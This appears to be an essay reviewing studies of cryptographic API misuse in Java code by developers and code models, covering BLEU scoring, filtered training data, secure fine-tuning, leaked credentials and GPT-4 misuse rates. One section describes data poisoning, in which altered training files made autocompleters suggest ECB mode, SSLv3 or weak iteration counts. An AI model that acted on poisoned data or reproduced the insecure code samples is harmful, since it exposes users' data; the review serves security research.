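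### Six kinds of misuse

Tony and colleagues sorted the misuses into six categories, from missing predicates, the most common, to missing method calls, the least common.

A missing predicate means that an object lacks something it needs for safe use. The CrySL rule for `Cipher`, for example, requires a key obtained in an approved way, such as through `KeyGenerator` or `SecretKeyFactory`. Tony and colleagues put much of the blame on the documentation of the JCA and Bouncy Castle, which often fails to explain which objects a class depends on. Working out these dependencies from several sources takes time, and a developer may settle for the first code that runs.

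Insecure defaults come second, mostly because of incomplete transformations:

```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES");                   // no mode: ECB
Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding");  // mode and padding named
```

Tony and colleagues suggest that many developers know to prefer AES to DES but don't realise that the mode matters too.

Incorrect encoding is about equally common. A program has to turn text into bytes before it can hash or encrypt it, and `text.getBytes()` uses whatever encoding the machine is set to. The letter é is one byte in the older Latin-1 encoding and two in UTF-8, so the password "café" can produce different hashes on different computers. Writing `text.getBytes(StandardCharsets.UTF_8)` fixes this. UTF-8 has been the default on every platform since Java 18, released in 2022.

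Tony and colleagues rate this mistake as less severe because it doesn't currently lead to serious attacks. It is a real bug, but it is doubtful whether it breaks a rule that the program's security depends on. If some of the 123 faulty sequences have no other fault, 59.7% overstates how often the code was insecure.

Incorrect randomisation is more dangerous. A typical example is an IV that the program never fills in:

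```java
byte[] iv = new byte[16];                        // sixteen zeros
IvParameterSpec spec = new IvParameterSpec(iv);
```

The fix is to call `new SecureRandom().nextBytes(iv)` between the two lines. The fault is a wrong value, but it shows up in a list of call names because the calls to `SecureRandom` are missing. Checking for these calls works only for encryption, because a program that decrypts has to use the IV that came with the message.

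The main incorrect method call was the use of `DESKeySpec`:

```java
DESKeySpec spec = new DESKeySpec(keyBytes);
SecretKeyFactory factory = SecretKeyFactory.getInstance("DES");
SecretKey key = factory.generateSecret(spec);
```

This weak cipher shows up in a list of call names only because DES has its own class. If the developer had written `new SecretKeySpec(keyBytes, "DES")`, the list would look the same as for AES. A few sequences also generated a public key instead of the required private one, or the reverse, which Tony and colleagues thought was accidental.

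Missing method calls were mostly `clearPassword` and `doFinal`. In the first fragment below, the password stays in memory after the program has derived the key:

```java
PBEKeySpec spec = new PBEKeySpec(password, salt, 100000, 256);
SecretKey key = factory.generateSecret(spec);
// missing: spec.clearPassword();
```

In the second, the program never finishes the encryption:

```java
cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key, ivSpec);
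byte[] ciphertext = cipher.update(message);
// missing: cipher.doFinal();
```

Tony and colleagues suggest that these omissions were rare because encryption without `doFinal` doesn't work properly, so developers notice. But Krüger's survey of Java libraries found that unfinished operations were the main type of call-sequence misuse. The results may differ partly because Tony and colleagues followed calls across methods by hand, so they wouldn't have counted a sequence as unfinished if another method completed it.

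### Bouncy Castle as a supposedly secure default

Tony and colleagues counted a bare `"AES"` as secure if the code named a provider, because they mistakenly believed that Bouncy Castle would then use CBC. Bouncy Castle used ECB for a plain `AES` in both version 1.46 and the much later 1.61. The Android survey by Egele and colleagues, which Tony and colleagues list among the sources for their rules, also names ECB as the Bouncy Castle default.

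CERT's secure-coding guideline *Do not use the Android cryptographic security provider encryption default for AES* also gives ECB as the default. It provides little additional evidence, since it is an unfinished draft and cites only the survey by Egele and colleagues.

The exemption was also too broad. Naming a provider changes nothing if that provider defaults to ECB, and Java's standard one does.

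Each wrongly passed sequence that had no other fault would add 1/206, or about half a percentage point, to the misuse rate. Ten would raise it from 59.7% to 64.6%. Tony and colleagues don't report how many sequences named a provider, so the size of the error is unknown. It makes the reported rate too low, whereas the encoding mistakes make it too high, so the two may partly cancel.

The corrected sequences may have the same problem. Tony and colleagues say that one way to repair an incomplete transformation is to name Bouncy Castle. If they repaired any sequences this way, the "correct" versions still encrypt in ECB mode, and a model that copied them would score higher on security.

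The study also gives a single misuse rate for the JCA and Bouncy Castle together, so it does not show how well people or models use Bouncy Castle's own interface. Call names would reveal more about that interface than about the JCA, because a list of calls shows when `CBCBlockCipher` is missing but not when a transformation string omits the mode.

A literature search found no later study of misuse in generated code that calls Bouncy Castle directly, though one may exist. The larger studies of language models focus on Java's standard interfaces. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), for instance, covers 23,760 generated programs, but its tasks are for the JCA and the Java Secure Socket Extension (JSSE), Java's standard interface for encrypted network connections.

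Research on post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, comes closer, because Java programmers can get the new algorithms from Bouncy Castle. *Assessing and Enhancing Quantum Readiness in Mobile Apps* (2025) reports that language models could do basic restructuring of Android code but fell short when the result had to be secure and compile. In *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?* (2025), AI agents made 160 attempts to convert programs, and 12 of the resulting patches passed the local checks but failed external requirements. Both papers evaluated whole conversions, so neither gives a misuse rate for Bouncy Castle calls.

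### How BLEU scores a sequence

Tony and colleagues scored the models with BLEU, a measure of similarity that researchers developed for machine translation. It compares a generated sequence with a reference by counting how many runs of one, two, three and four consecutive calls also appear in the reference. In the version that Gu and colleagues used for DeepAPI,

pₙ = (matching runs of n calls + 1) / (all runs of n calls in the output + 1)

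BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short output. If the output has c calls and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c ≥ r and e^(1 − r/c) when c < r.

The following sequence, adapted from an example that Tony and colleagues give, derives an encryption key from a password:

1. `SecureRandom.new`
2. `SecureRandom.nextBytes`
3. `PBEKeySpec.new`
4. `SecretKeyFactory.getInstance`
5. `SecretKeyFactory.generateSecret`
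6. `SecretKey.getEncoded`
7. `SecretKeySpec.new`
8. `PBEKeySpec.clearPassword`

If a model leaves out call 2, which fills the salt with random bytes, the salt is all zeros for every user. The seven remaining calls all appear in the reference, so p₁ = 8/8. Five of the six pairs match, so p₂ = 6/7, and likewise p₃ = 5/6 and p₄ = 4/5. The length penalty is e^(1 − 8/7), about 0.867. The score is 0.867 × (4/7)^(1/4), or 75.4%.

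Other changes to the same sequence give these scores:

| Change | BLEU | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| `PBEKeySpec.new` receives an iteration count of 1 | 100% | Attackers can test passwords very quickly |
| `clearPassword` is missing | 86.7% | The password stays in memory |
| `SecureRandom.getInstance` replaces `SecureRandom.new` | 86.3% | None |
| `SecureRandom.nextBytes` is missing | 75.4% | Every user has the same salt |
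| `SecureRandom.generateSeed` replaces `SecureRandom.nextBytes` | 75.1% | None |
| `Random` replaces `SecureRandom` in both calls | 72.6% | The salt is predictable |

The score has almost no relation to security. One harmless change lowers it slightly more than forgetting to clear the password does, and another lowers it slightly more than using the same salt for everyone. The worst mistake in the table doesn't lower the score at all, because the iteration count is an argument and the sequence doesn't include arguments.

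The human-written sequences show the same thing on a larger scale. Their average similarity to the corrected versions was 80.14%, although more than half contained a misuse. Since 83 scored 100%, the other 123 must have averaged about 67%. Tony and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from machine translation that a score above 50% is very good. They warn that a high score doesn't make the code safe, because a small change that alters what the code does may lower the BLEU score only slightly.

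A sequence also scores above zero on BLEU even if every call in it is wrong, because the formula adds one to each count. If the generated sequence and the reference each have eight calls and none match, the score is (1/9 × 1/8 × 1/7 × 1/6)^(1/4), or 13.5%.

### How the three models performed

Tony and colleagues tested DeepAPI and two variants. For DeepAPI-plusSec, they added the missing cryptographic words to DeepAPI's vocabulary and continued its training on their 213 sequences. For DeepAPI-onlySec, they trained the same kind of network from scratch on only those sequences. They tested both variants by ten-fold cross-validation, generating the sequences for each tenth of the data with a model trained on the other nine tenths.

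| Model | Similarity to the original sequences | Similarity to the corrected sequences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAPI | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepAPI-plusSec | 26.3% | 22.9% or 19.2% |
| DeepAPI-onlySec | 37.6% | 31.9% |

The paper gives two figures for DeepAPI-plusSec's similarity to the corrected sequences, 19.2% and 22.9%. It describes DeepAPI-onlySec as 1.6 times better on this measure, which fits 19.2% (a ratio of 1.66) but not 22.9% (1.39). However, the same sentence describes DeepAPI-onlySec as "almost 5" times better than DeepAPI, when the ratio is 4.3, so these ratios are too imprecise to show which figure is correct. The models rank in the same order with either figure.

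DeepAPI scored 54.42% on general Java tasks but only 10.2% on cryptography, which is roughly the score that the formula in *Deep API Learning* gives to entirely incorrect output.

Much of this failure comes from DeepAPI's limited vocabulary. It contains only the 10,000 most frequent words in the training sequences and lacks 94 of the 219 different words in the cryptographic sequences, so DeepAPI could not have produced those 94 for any request. It also lacked 44 of the 219 words in the descriptions. Tony and colleagues attribute the gaps to the rarity of cryptography in DeepAPI's data. They found a JCA or Bouncy Castle class in only about 2% of its 10,000 test sequences.

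Rarity can't be the full explanation. If the training set had the same 2% share, it contained about 150,000 sequences with some cryptography, hundreds of times more than the 213 that produced a better model. DeepAPI would have missed Bouncy Castle's own calls even if every project on GitHub had used them, because Gu and colleagues limited it to Java's standard library.

This test was also harder than DeepAPI's original evaluation. In the cryptographic set, 61% of sequences had more than seven calls, compared with 24.5% in DeepAPI's data, and many spanned several methods. A model trained on single methods had little chance of reproducing those sequences in full.

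There are two reasons to discount DeepAPI-onlySec's success somewhat. It chose from 219 words, while DeepAPI chose from 10,000, so a lucky match was more likely. Each project also supplied about five sequences, and code from one project tends to look alike. If Tony and colleagues split their data by sequence and not by project, the model could have scored well by copying a training sequence similar to the test sequence. Newer designs might do better with so little data. *Deep API Learning Revisited* (2022) tested DeepAPI's method alongside CodeBERT, a network pretrained on many pairs of code and text, but it used general programming tasks.

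All three models produced sequences closer to the human originals than to the corrected versions. The models may have learned the mistakes, but sequence length could also explain the gap. Many corrections add a call, so the corrected sequences are probably longer, and BLEU penalises output that is too short. A model that left out calls at random would show the same gap. Both variants had also trained on the originals, so their output should resemble the originals whether the calls they copied were good or bad.

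Tony and colleagues treat similarity to the corrected sequences as a measure of security and conclude that specialised training improved it. They also point out that the original sequences were already 80.14% similar to the corrected ones, so a model that imitates the originals better will automatically score better on security. A model that copied every original exactly would score 80.14%, far above any of the three models, even though 59.7% of its output would contain a misuse. The rise from 7.5% to 31.9% therefore shows that the models got better at imitating human code, but not whether their code became safer.

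Finding that out would have required reading the output and counting the misuses. Tony and colleagues decided against it because no model scored above 31.9%. This was reasonable for DeepAPI, because when most of a sequence is wrong, a missing `doFinal` may be just another error rather than a pattern learned from GitHub. The decision is less convincing for DeepAPI-onlySec, which scored above the 30% they cite as the threshold for understandable output. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (2024) later counted misuses in complete programs written by ChatGPT and identified ten types of JCA misuse.

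Tony and colleagues recommend training on correct data, but they trained none of their models that way and used the corrected sequences only for scoring. They already had both the original and the corrected sequences, so they could have trained one copy of the small network on each set and begun to test whether mistakes in the training data cause mistakes in the output.

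## What happens when the training data is changed

Changing a code model's training data can make its cryptographic suggestions insecure. In the clearest experiment, a model that had never ranked ECB mode first did so every time after further training on altered files. It's less clear whether the ordinary mistakes on GitHub cause the misuses in ordinary generated code. No published study seems to have trained one copy of a model on Java cryptographic code with these mistakes and another on code without them, then compared the number of misuses in their output.

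### How altered files changed the choice of encryption mode

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) studied whether an attacker could make autocompleters, which suggest the next piece of code while a programmer types, recommend insecure options. Their measurements of the unaltered models are just as useful here, because they show what a model learns from public code without any attack.

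They worked with two models that had learned from public Python repositories. One was based on GPT-2, an early language model with a little over 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other was Pythia, an older type of network that Microsoft had used in an extension for its Visual Studio editor. The group placed lines that choose a cryptographic option in up to 1,500 files and recorded what each model suggested at that point. They did this before and after training the models further on files in which the insecure option was the one chosen. These are the results for the GPT-2 model:

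| Insecure option | First suggestion, before | First suggestion, after | Average probability, before | Average probability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 0.0% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 100.0% |
| SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for encrypted connections | 2.2% | 93.0% | 21.4% | 91.5% |
| Too few iterations when deriving a key from a password | 0.6% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 100.0% |

The unaltered model never ranked ECB first, but it ranked ECB among its top five suggestions every time. A tool that shows only the top suggestion would therefore never show ECB, while one that samples by probability would show it about once in thirteen attempts.

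The 0.0% offers only limited reassurance, because in this test the developer had already begun to name a mode and the model only had to finish the name. Most of the apps with ECB in the survey by Egele and colleagues had it because nobody named a mode, and this test can't detect that mistake. A program can also be insecure when the model's suggestion is good. In one music downloader that Schuster and colleagues used as a case study, the unaltered model gave CBC a probability of 92.9%, which matched the developer's choice, but the developer had hard-coded the IV.

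Training on the altered files barely affected the model's other suggestions. Its five suggestions included the developer's actual choice 92.7% of the time before the ECB training and 91.8% afterward. A general accuracy test would probably not have revealed the effect of the ECB training.

Pythia's rate of suggesting ECB first, by contrast, rose only from 0.0% to 0.1%, although its rate for SSLv3 rose from 0.0% to 92.7%. The number of insecure suggestions therefore depends on the network's design and how its developers train it, as well as on the number of insecure examples in the training data.

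In one variant of the experiment, the added files also included secure examples, which used CBC. These examples lowered the average probability that the GPT-2 model assigned to ECB from 7.7% to 0.3% in the kind of code they represented.

Most of these figures come from further training of a finished model. Schuster and colleagues also trained new models on the original training data with altered files added, and report that this influenced the suggestions too.

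These experiments meet the main requirement for showing cause, since the researchers changed the data and then measured the same model on the same task. But the added files were artificial and all pushed the model toward the same choice, whereas real repositories contain a mix of ECB, CBC and GCM. In a trivial sense, all of the original 7.8% came from training data, because a model has nowhere else to learn the name "ECB". It is still unknown how closely the rate of insecure suggestions follows the rate of insecure code in the training data. A model that learned from half as many ECB examples might suggest ECB half as often, or just as often. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and this version was not trained on instructions or human feedback, which developers now add.

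### Completion networks trained on screened code

In *Embedding Code Contexts for Cryptographic API Suggestion*, Xiao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) built Multi-HyLSTM, a network that suggests the next call in Java cryptographic code. They ran CryptoGuard over their training data and kept only the code it classified as secure, "to avoid data poisoning", citing Schuster and colleagues.

*Specializing Neural Networks for Cryptographic Code Completion Applications* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses code from Android apps in Google's app store, not GitHub. For the final version, the paper reports 774,460 cryptographic calls from 64,478 apps, though elsewhere it gives the number of apps as 107,282.

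DeepAPI learned from one method at a time and so missed calls that a program makes elsewhere. Multi-HyLSTM avoids this problem by analysing the whole program first:

1. The analysis starts at the call that the network has to predict and traces backwards through the program, keeping only the statements that influence that call.
2. Where the programmer calls a method of their own, the analysis replaces the call with the contents of that method, so that mostly standard library calls remain.
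3. It links two calls when the result of one flows into the other. Each chain of links that leads to the target is a dependence path.
4. The network reads up to five of these paths, combines them and predicts the call.

Xiao and colleagues give an example in which the next call is `Cipher.init`, which comes in several forms. One path alone doesn't show whether the call should include an IV. A second path contains the transformation `AES/CBC/PKCS7Padding`, and a third shows that the program has just created an IV. With all three, the network picks the right form. Without the additional paths, it may leave out the IV that the developer had prepared, so missing context can cause mistakes even if every training example was correct.

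Multi-HyLSTM's first suggestion matched the developer's call 91.41% of the time, compared with 77.44% for SLANG, an earlier research tool. On a separate set of 245 calls, it scored 88.98% and the commercial tool Codota scored 64.90%. The paper's abstract reports 98.99%, but that figure uses a looser measure, which counts any call that followed the same path somewhere in the collected apps as correct. By that measure, accuracy was 83.02% on paths absent from the training data. Judging from the separate scores for old and new paths, only about 4% of the test cases can have been new, which is why the overall figure is much higher.

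Cryptographic code is extremely repetitive once the analysis has removed everything else. Of the about 4.66 million dependence paths in the 2021 dataset, only 23,128 were distinct, so each appeared about 200 times on average.

*Measurement of Embedding Choices on Cryptographic API Completion Tasks* (Xiao, Song and colleagues, 2024) later measured how much the analysis helps. A simpler network reached 92.04% with dependence paths but only 55.96% when it read the calls in the order they appear in the compiled code. GraphCodeBERT, a general code model from Microsoft, averaged 59.94% on three smaller sets of apps, even after training on the same task.

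None of these figures measures security, and the papers don't report checking the suggestions for misuse. Xiao and colleagues screened the code so that the network wouldn't learn insecure patterns, and so that a secure suggestion wouldn't be marked wrong because the original developer had made a mistake. Both reasons are sensible, but the group never trained a copy of the network on unscreened code, so the effect of the screening is unknown. Most of the training runs for Multi-HyLSTM finished within five hours, so a second run would have taken little time. Xiao's dissertation, *Neural Network-based Methodologies for Securing Cryptographic Code* (2022), presents the link between good training code and secure suggestions as an expectation.

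Even that second run might have shown very little, because the CryptoGuard screening mostly looks for bad values, while Multi-HyLSTM suggests calls and leaves the values to the programmer. The misuses Multi-HyLSTM could reproduce are mainly missing or wrong calls, such as a forgotten `doFinal`, which CryptoGuard can fail to detect.

The network's errors say more about cause than its accuracy does. In one case, an ordinary network of the same family gave a wrong answer that followed a pattern with 5,891 occurrences in the training data, while the correct continuation had four. Xiao and colleagues fixed this without touching the data. They changed the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

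loss = ½ × (penalty for the final call) + ½ × (average penalty over all calls in the path)

Giving extra weight to the final call, which the network has to suggest, increases the penalty for following a common pattern when an earlier call in the path indicates a different one. If an insecure pattern is common and its secure variant is rare, a developer could in principle use the same method to favour the secure variant without removing any code.

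In the 2024 comparison, a network also correctly predicted a sequence that was absent from its training data. One form of `MessageDigest.getInstance`, in which the program also names a provider, appeared 178 times in the training data and was never followed by `digest`. The network suggested `digest` anyway, because it had learned that this form resembles a much more common one. Generalising like this is useful, but it could also lead a model to write an insecure sequence that its developers had removed from every training file.

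### Training with and without the flawed functions

*Taught by the Flawed* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of ordinary mistakes. The researchers ran a static analysis tool over an existing collection of Python code and kept only the functions in which the tool found no vulnerability. The model trained on the filtered functions wrote code that had fewer security issues and was about as likely to work.

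The flaws here were ones that programmers had left in the training data, not ones planted by an attacker or introduced through artificial code, and removing them made the output safer. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model's mistakes come partly from mistakes in its data. The result covers vulnerabilities in general, though, so the improvement for cryptographic code alone could be larger, smaller or absent.

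Filtering out insecure functions also leaves less cryptographic code in the training data. If a filter deletes every function that uses MD5, the model may make fewer hashing mistakes either because it writes less hashing code or because it has learned to hash properly. Replacing each flawed function with a corrected version would separate these explanations, since the amount of cryptographic code would stay the same. The corrected Java sequences that Tony and colleagues wrote would suit such a test.

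Researchers can also overestimate the benefit of filtering if they use similar tools to filter the training data and to judge the output. A model that has never seen the patterns a tool recognises will do well on that tool's test, even if it makes other mistakes just as often.

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends filtering vulnerable code out of training data before the main training. It warns that corrections face "an uphill battle" once a model has learned insecure patterns. Experiments with such corrections give some reason to doubt that warning.

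### Fine-tuning on secure code

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. It is far cheaper than training a new model from scratch, and companies can do it without revealing what the original training data contained.

A related method, SVEN, steers an existing model while it writes, leaving the model itself unchanged. In *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev used a modest number of examples to train short sequences of numbers that do the steering. They tested this on CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its code was secure 59.1% of the time without steering, 92.3% with a sequence trained to favour secure code and 36.8% with one trained to favour vulnerable code. However, none of the nine classes of weakness in the training examples was specifically about cryptography.

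*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) presents SafeCoder, which does change the model and does include some cryptography. Its training examples are programs from before and after a programmer fixed a security flaw. Most of the text in two such versions is identical, so SafeCoder concentrates on the tokens that the fix changed, about 9% of the total. If the model gives a token the probability p, the penalty is

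- −log p for a changed token in the secure version
- −log(1 − p) for a changed token in the insecure version

Suppose a fix replaced `md5` with a proper password hash. If the model gives `md5` a probability of 90% there, the penalty is −log(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3. At 10%, the penalty is about 0.1. Training therefore lowers the probability of `md5` and raises that of the replacement, with little change to the surrounding code.

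SafeCoder made output about 30% more secure across the weaknesses it covers, with little loss in general ability. Its training examples follow the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws. Of these, 26 cover weak cryptography (CWE-327, "broken or risky cryptographic algorithm"), with 23 in Python, three in Go and none in Java. One of the scenarios is hashing a password in Python, but the 30% figure combines all classes, so it can't serve as an estimate for cryptography.

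CWE-327 also covers only some of the common misuses. The catalogue lists hard-coded keys, predictable IVs and overly fast password hashes under separate numbers. A model could learn to avoid MD5 and DES but still encrypt every message with the same IV.

The SafeCoder paper also tested prompts that asked for secure code. Leading instruction-trained models did not produce significantly more secure code, even when the prompt named and described CWE-327. At least for those models, training on a little over a thousand examples improved security more than an explicit request did.

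Training on secure examples can reduce insecure output, but this doesn't show that insecure examples caused it. Fine-tuning could suppress `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` whether the model had learned it from GitHub or from the Java manual.

Because fine-tuning can make generated code more secure, it is harder to tell why a commercial model's use of cryptography has changed. Companies seldom publish the examples they use for instruction and feedback training. If a new model uses GCM where its predecessor used ECB, the change may come from cleaner code in the main training data or from a few thousand corrections during fine-tuning.

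### Credentials that models copy from public code

Unlike the use of ECB mode, a secret key in a generated program can show where the model learned it. For example, an access key for Amazon's cloud service has a fixed beginning followed by 16 characters, each a digit or a capital letter, which allows 36¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁴, different keys. If a model generates one that also appears in a public file, that key was almost certainly in its training data.

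In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested six tools on 900 GitHub files that contained credentials for online services, with 50 files for each of 18 types of credential. They removed the credential from each file and let the tools fill the gap. They discarded answers that had the wrong format or were obviously made up, such as a row of identical letters, and searched GitHub for the rest.

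| Tool | Plausible credentials | Found on GitHub | Same as the one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 103 |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 11 |
| Code Llama | 100 | 24 | 11 |
| Stable Code | 52 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini | 444 | 8 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 94 | 4 | 3 |

Copilot's count is high partly because it offered up to ten suggestions for each file, while CodeWhisperer offered one. The matches make up between 2% (Gemini) and 24% (Code Llama) of plausible credentials. GitHub's search is incomplete, so the true numbers may be higher. The versions tested are also old, since the group tested the two commercial completion tools in the summer of 2023 and the others in early 2024.

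For ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues tried only credentials meant for testing payment systems. Two worked, and both were examples from the official documentation of Stripe, a payment company. Five of the six tools had produced one of them. A match on GitHub therefore doesn't prove that a tool learned from a careless developer, because the key may have come from documentation that thousands of developers copied. The same uncertainty applies to calls like `Cipher.getInstance("AES")`, which contain no unique string to search for.

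Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. With the filter on, the number of plausible credentials fell from 2,702 to 1,396, and the share identical to the removed credentials fell from 4% to 2%. Some copies may have remained because the filter compares each suggestion together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, so it can miss a key copied into different code.

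These results show that code models retain specific strings from public code. Every file in the test already had a gap where a credential belonged, so the results don't show how often a model hard-codes a key without that cue. Only 65 of the 900 files were in Java, and the credentials were for online services, not for encryption.

Most of the plausible credentials did not match anything on GitHub. Copilot alone produced about 2,500 unmatched credentials, many of them probably invented in the right format. This may matter more than copying for the security of a generated program, because an invented encryption key in the source code is as exposed as a copied one. In such cases, the model has learned to put a key in the code.

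### Models with secret training data

The companies behind most widely used models don't let outsiders retrain them or see their training data. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) describes how users can send code to a completion service but can't see how the company trained its model. The paper deals with membership inference, a way of working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular file was in its training data. This can help a programmer whose code a company used without permission. It is less useful for explaining why a model misuses cryptographic APIs, because a model trained on a file with ECB has usually been trained on thousands of others, some with ECB and some without.

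Researchers who study these models have to infer the cause of insecure code from the output. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that models repeatedly wrote C code that reserved memory without checking for a particular overflow. It suggests that the training data is responsible, because most C code on the internet also lacks the check. Asking for secure code improved the results by only 4 percentage points on average, which the paper takes as further support for this explanation.

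The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because a model rewarded for short programs that pass tests might drop the check even if all its training code had included it. Leaving out the check shortens the program, and the shorter program still passes any test that doesn't involve an enormous number.

The same researchers asked five models to review vulnerable code that the models had written, and the models detected the flaw in 70 of 89 cases. This suggests that adding more secure code to the training data might not help much by itself, since the models have often already learned enough to recognise the mistakes they make. It also fits what Schuster and colleagues saw in their much smaller model, which ranked the secure and insecure modes next to each other. Changing the training examples was enough to make it switch between them.

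Researchers could test the effect of changing the training data on models whose data is public. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (2024) uses 2,400 files with missing credentials to study one such model, StarCoder2-15B, whose training collection, The Stack v2, is open to researchers. They could take the Java cryptographic code in such a collection, correct the misuses in one copy and train a small model on each version. Comparing the two models would show how much of a model's misuse comes from mistakes in public code, but not how much of that misuse survives the instruction and feedback training that companies add to their own models.

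## GPT-4 on Java security tasks

In September 2023, GPT-4 wrote 732 usable programs for the Java Cryptography Architecture (JCA), Java's standard cryptographic interface, and 62% of them contained at least one misuse. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues reported their test in 2024 in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*. They noted that an earlier survey had classed a similar share of JCA uses on GitHub, 64%, as misuses, and suggested that the model's mistakes might be linked to those in its training data. Because one figure counts programs and the other counts JCA uses, their similarity is weak evidence of a link. Some of GPT-4's individual mistakes are better evidence.

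GPT-4 is long out of date, but later studies reuse the group's tasks and list of misuses, so how the group chose and counted them still matters.

### The tasks and the checks

The group wrote 48 tasks, three for each of 16 security functions. Nine functions belong to the JCA and three to the JSSE. The other four involve Google logins and permissions through OAuth, fingerprint login, and a service that checks whether an Android app is genuine.

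The group took thirty tasks from earlier experiments with human programmers and six from documentation, and invented the other twelve. A typical task is "Develop a Java program to derive cryptographic keys from a user's password", followed by a note to use Java's standard APIs. The group did not ask for secure code in any task, because it wanted to imitate ordinary developers, who often overlook security. Its guidelines also called for tasks complex enough to expose API misuse, so the results describe code in which mistakes are easy to make.

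GPT-4 answered each task 30 times, which gave 1,440 answers. The group then applied two filters:

1. They kept the 1,057 answers that compiled. If GPT-4 had split a program into several pieces, they joined the pieces first, and they overlooked errors caused by placeholders for things like account keys.
2. They removed 111 programs that did not use the interface the task was meant to test, which left 946. Ten of these used a login standard outside the study's scope, so the group looked for misuses in 936.

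For the JCA, the second filter removed only eight programs. Two used Java's ordinary random number generator for a cryptographic purpose, and six used a plain hash where the task needed something else. Counting all eight as insecure would raise the JCA misuse rate by less than half a percentage point.

The filter matters more for the JSSE. Of the 66 programs that compiled for the task of checking a server's certificate, it excluded 39 because they did not use `TrustManager`, the interface for such checks. Some of these may have relied on Java's default implementation, which does validate certificates. All 27 remaining programs had a misuse, but this 100% rate may partly reflect which programs the filter kept.

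To find misuses of the JCA and JSSE, the group ran CryptoGuard and then reviewed the results by hand, discarding false alarms and looking for misuses the tool had missed. They had good reason not to rely on the tool alone. Zhang, Kabir and colleagues compared six detectors in *Automatic Detection of Java Cryptographic API Misuses* and found that none was consistently the best. On one collection of known misuses, CryptoGuard raised no false alarms but found only 49% of the misuses. Rahaman and colleagues, who built CryptoGuard, note that it can miss a fixed key that the program converts from hexadecimal text, as in `DatatypeConverter.parseHexBinary("6A5B7C8A")`, which a person reading the code would spot immediately.

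No suitable tool existed for the other interfaces, so the group checked those programs by hand. Three developers with security expertise then each reviewed a third of the results and agreed with the group on every misuse it had identified. Their agreement is reassuring, though people are more likely to agree with an existing label than to choose the same label independently.

### Misuse rates by function

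The table covers the nine JCA functions. Each rate is the share of programs with misuse among those that compiled and used the intended interface. A program can have more than one misuse, so the counts in the last column can add up to more than the number of programs.

| Function | Programs | Misuse rate | Misuses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric encryption | 89 | 100% | ECB mode (86), fixed or predictable key (37) |
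| Symmetric encryption in CBC mode | 86 | 91% | fixed or predictable key (77), predictable IV (71) |
| Asymmetric encryption | 85 | 24% | short key (20) |
| Digital signatures | 83 | 55% | short key (45) |
| Hashing | 86 | 19% | broken hash function (13) |
| Message authentication codes | 88 | 95% | fixed or predictable key (84), weak algorithm (5) |
| Deriving a key from a password | 69 | 86% | predictable salt (57), fixed password (33), too few iterations (3) |
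| Key storage | 59 | 100% | fixed password (59) |
| Random numbers | 87 | 3% | predictable seed (3) |

A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that depends on a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce a valid one. The paper's hashing figures are slightly inconsistent, because it reports 16 insecure programs but a broken hash function in only 13. Using 13 would lower the rate of insecure hashing programs from 19% to 15%.

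In total, 454 of the 732 JCA programs (62%) had a misuse. Rates for individual functions ranged from 3% to 100%, and few were near 62%.

The JSSE programs did worse, with misuses in 126 of 148 (85%). All 76 programs that opened an encrypted connection failed to check that the server's name matched its certificate. Of the 45 programs written to check the name, 23 had a misuse, typically a method that returns `true` for any server. All 56 programs for Google accounts and fingerprint login also had at least one misuse. Across all the interfaces, the misuse rate was 68%, which the paper rounds to 70%.

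In 40 of the 48 tasks, GPT-4's first answer failed to compile, did not use the right interface or contained a detected misuse. Six of the other eight tasks were about hashing or random numbers.

### Fixed keys and passwords

The most common fault was a hard-coded secret, such as an AES key made from the text `ThisIsASecretKey`. This fault appeared in 290 of the 454 faulty JCA programs, with fixed or predictable keys in 198 and fixed passwords in the other 92.

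GPT-4 may have learned to hard-code passwords from GitHub, where the practice is common, but the tasks also encourage it. A program written to "store a cryptographic key in a keystore file" needs a password to protect the file, and the prompt doesn't specify where the password should come from. A complete program has to ask the user for the password, read it from somewhere or include a made-up one, and GPT-4 included a made-up one in all 59 programs.

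The three tasks for symmetric encryption show how much the prompt's wording matters. With the same model and training data, 6 of 30 programs had a fixed or predictable key when the task was only to encrypt, and 19 of 30 did when it was only to decrypt. An encrypting program can generate a new key, but a decrypting program needs the key used to encrypt the data, which the prompt didn't supply.

A fixed key is a serious misuse in a finished product, but in a demonstration it may be a placeholder that the developer will replace. If fixed keys and passwords did not count as misuses, about 305 of the 732 programs (42%) would still contain a misuse. That figure probably understates GPT-4's misuse rate, since the survey by Rahaman and colleagues found default passwords of this kind in widely used Apache projects. Still, about 20 percentage points of the 62% misuse rate depend on whether placeholder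 secrets are counted.

### ECB mode and constant IVs

GPT-4 used ECB in 86 of the 89 programs for symmetric encryption. Mousavi and colleagues partly blame Java's default, but the example they print names ECB explicitly:

```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding");
```

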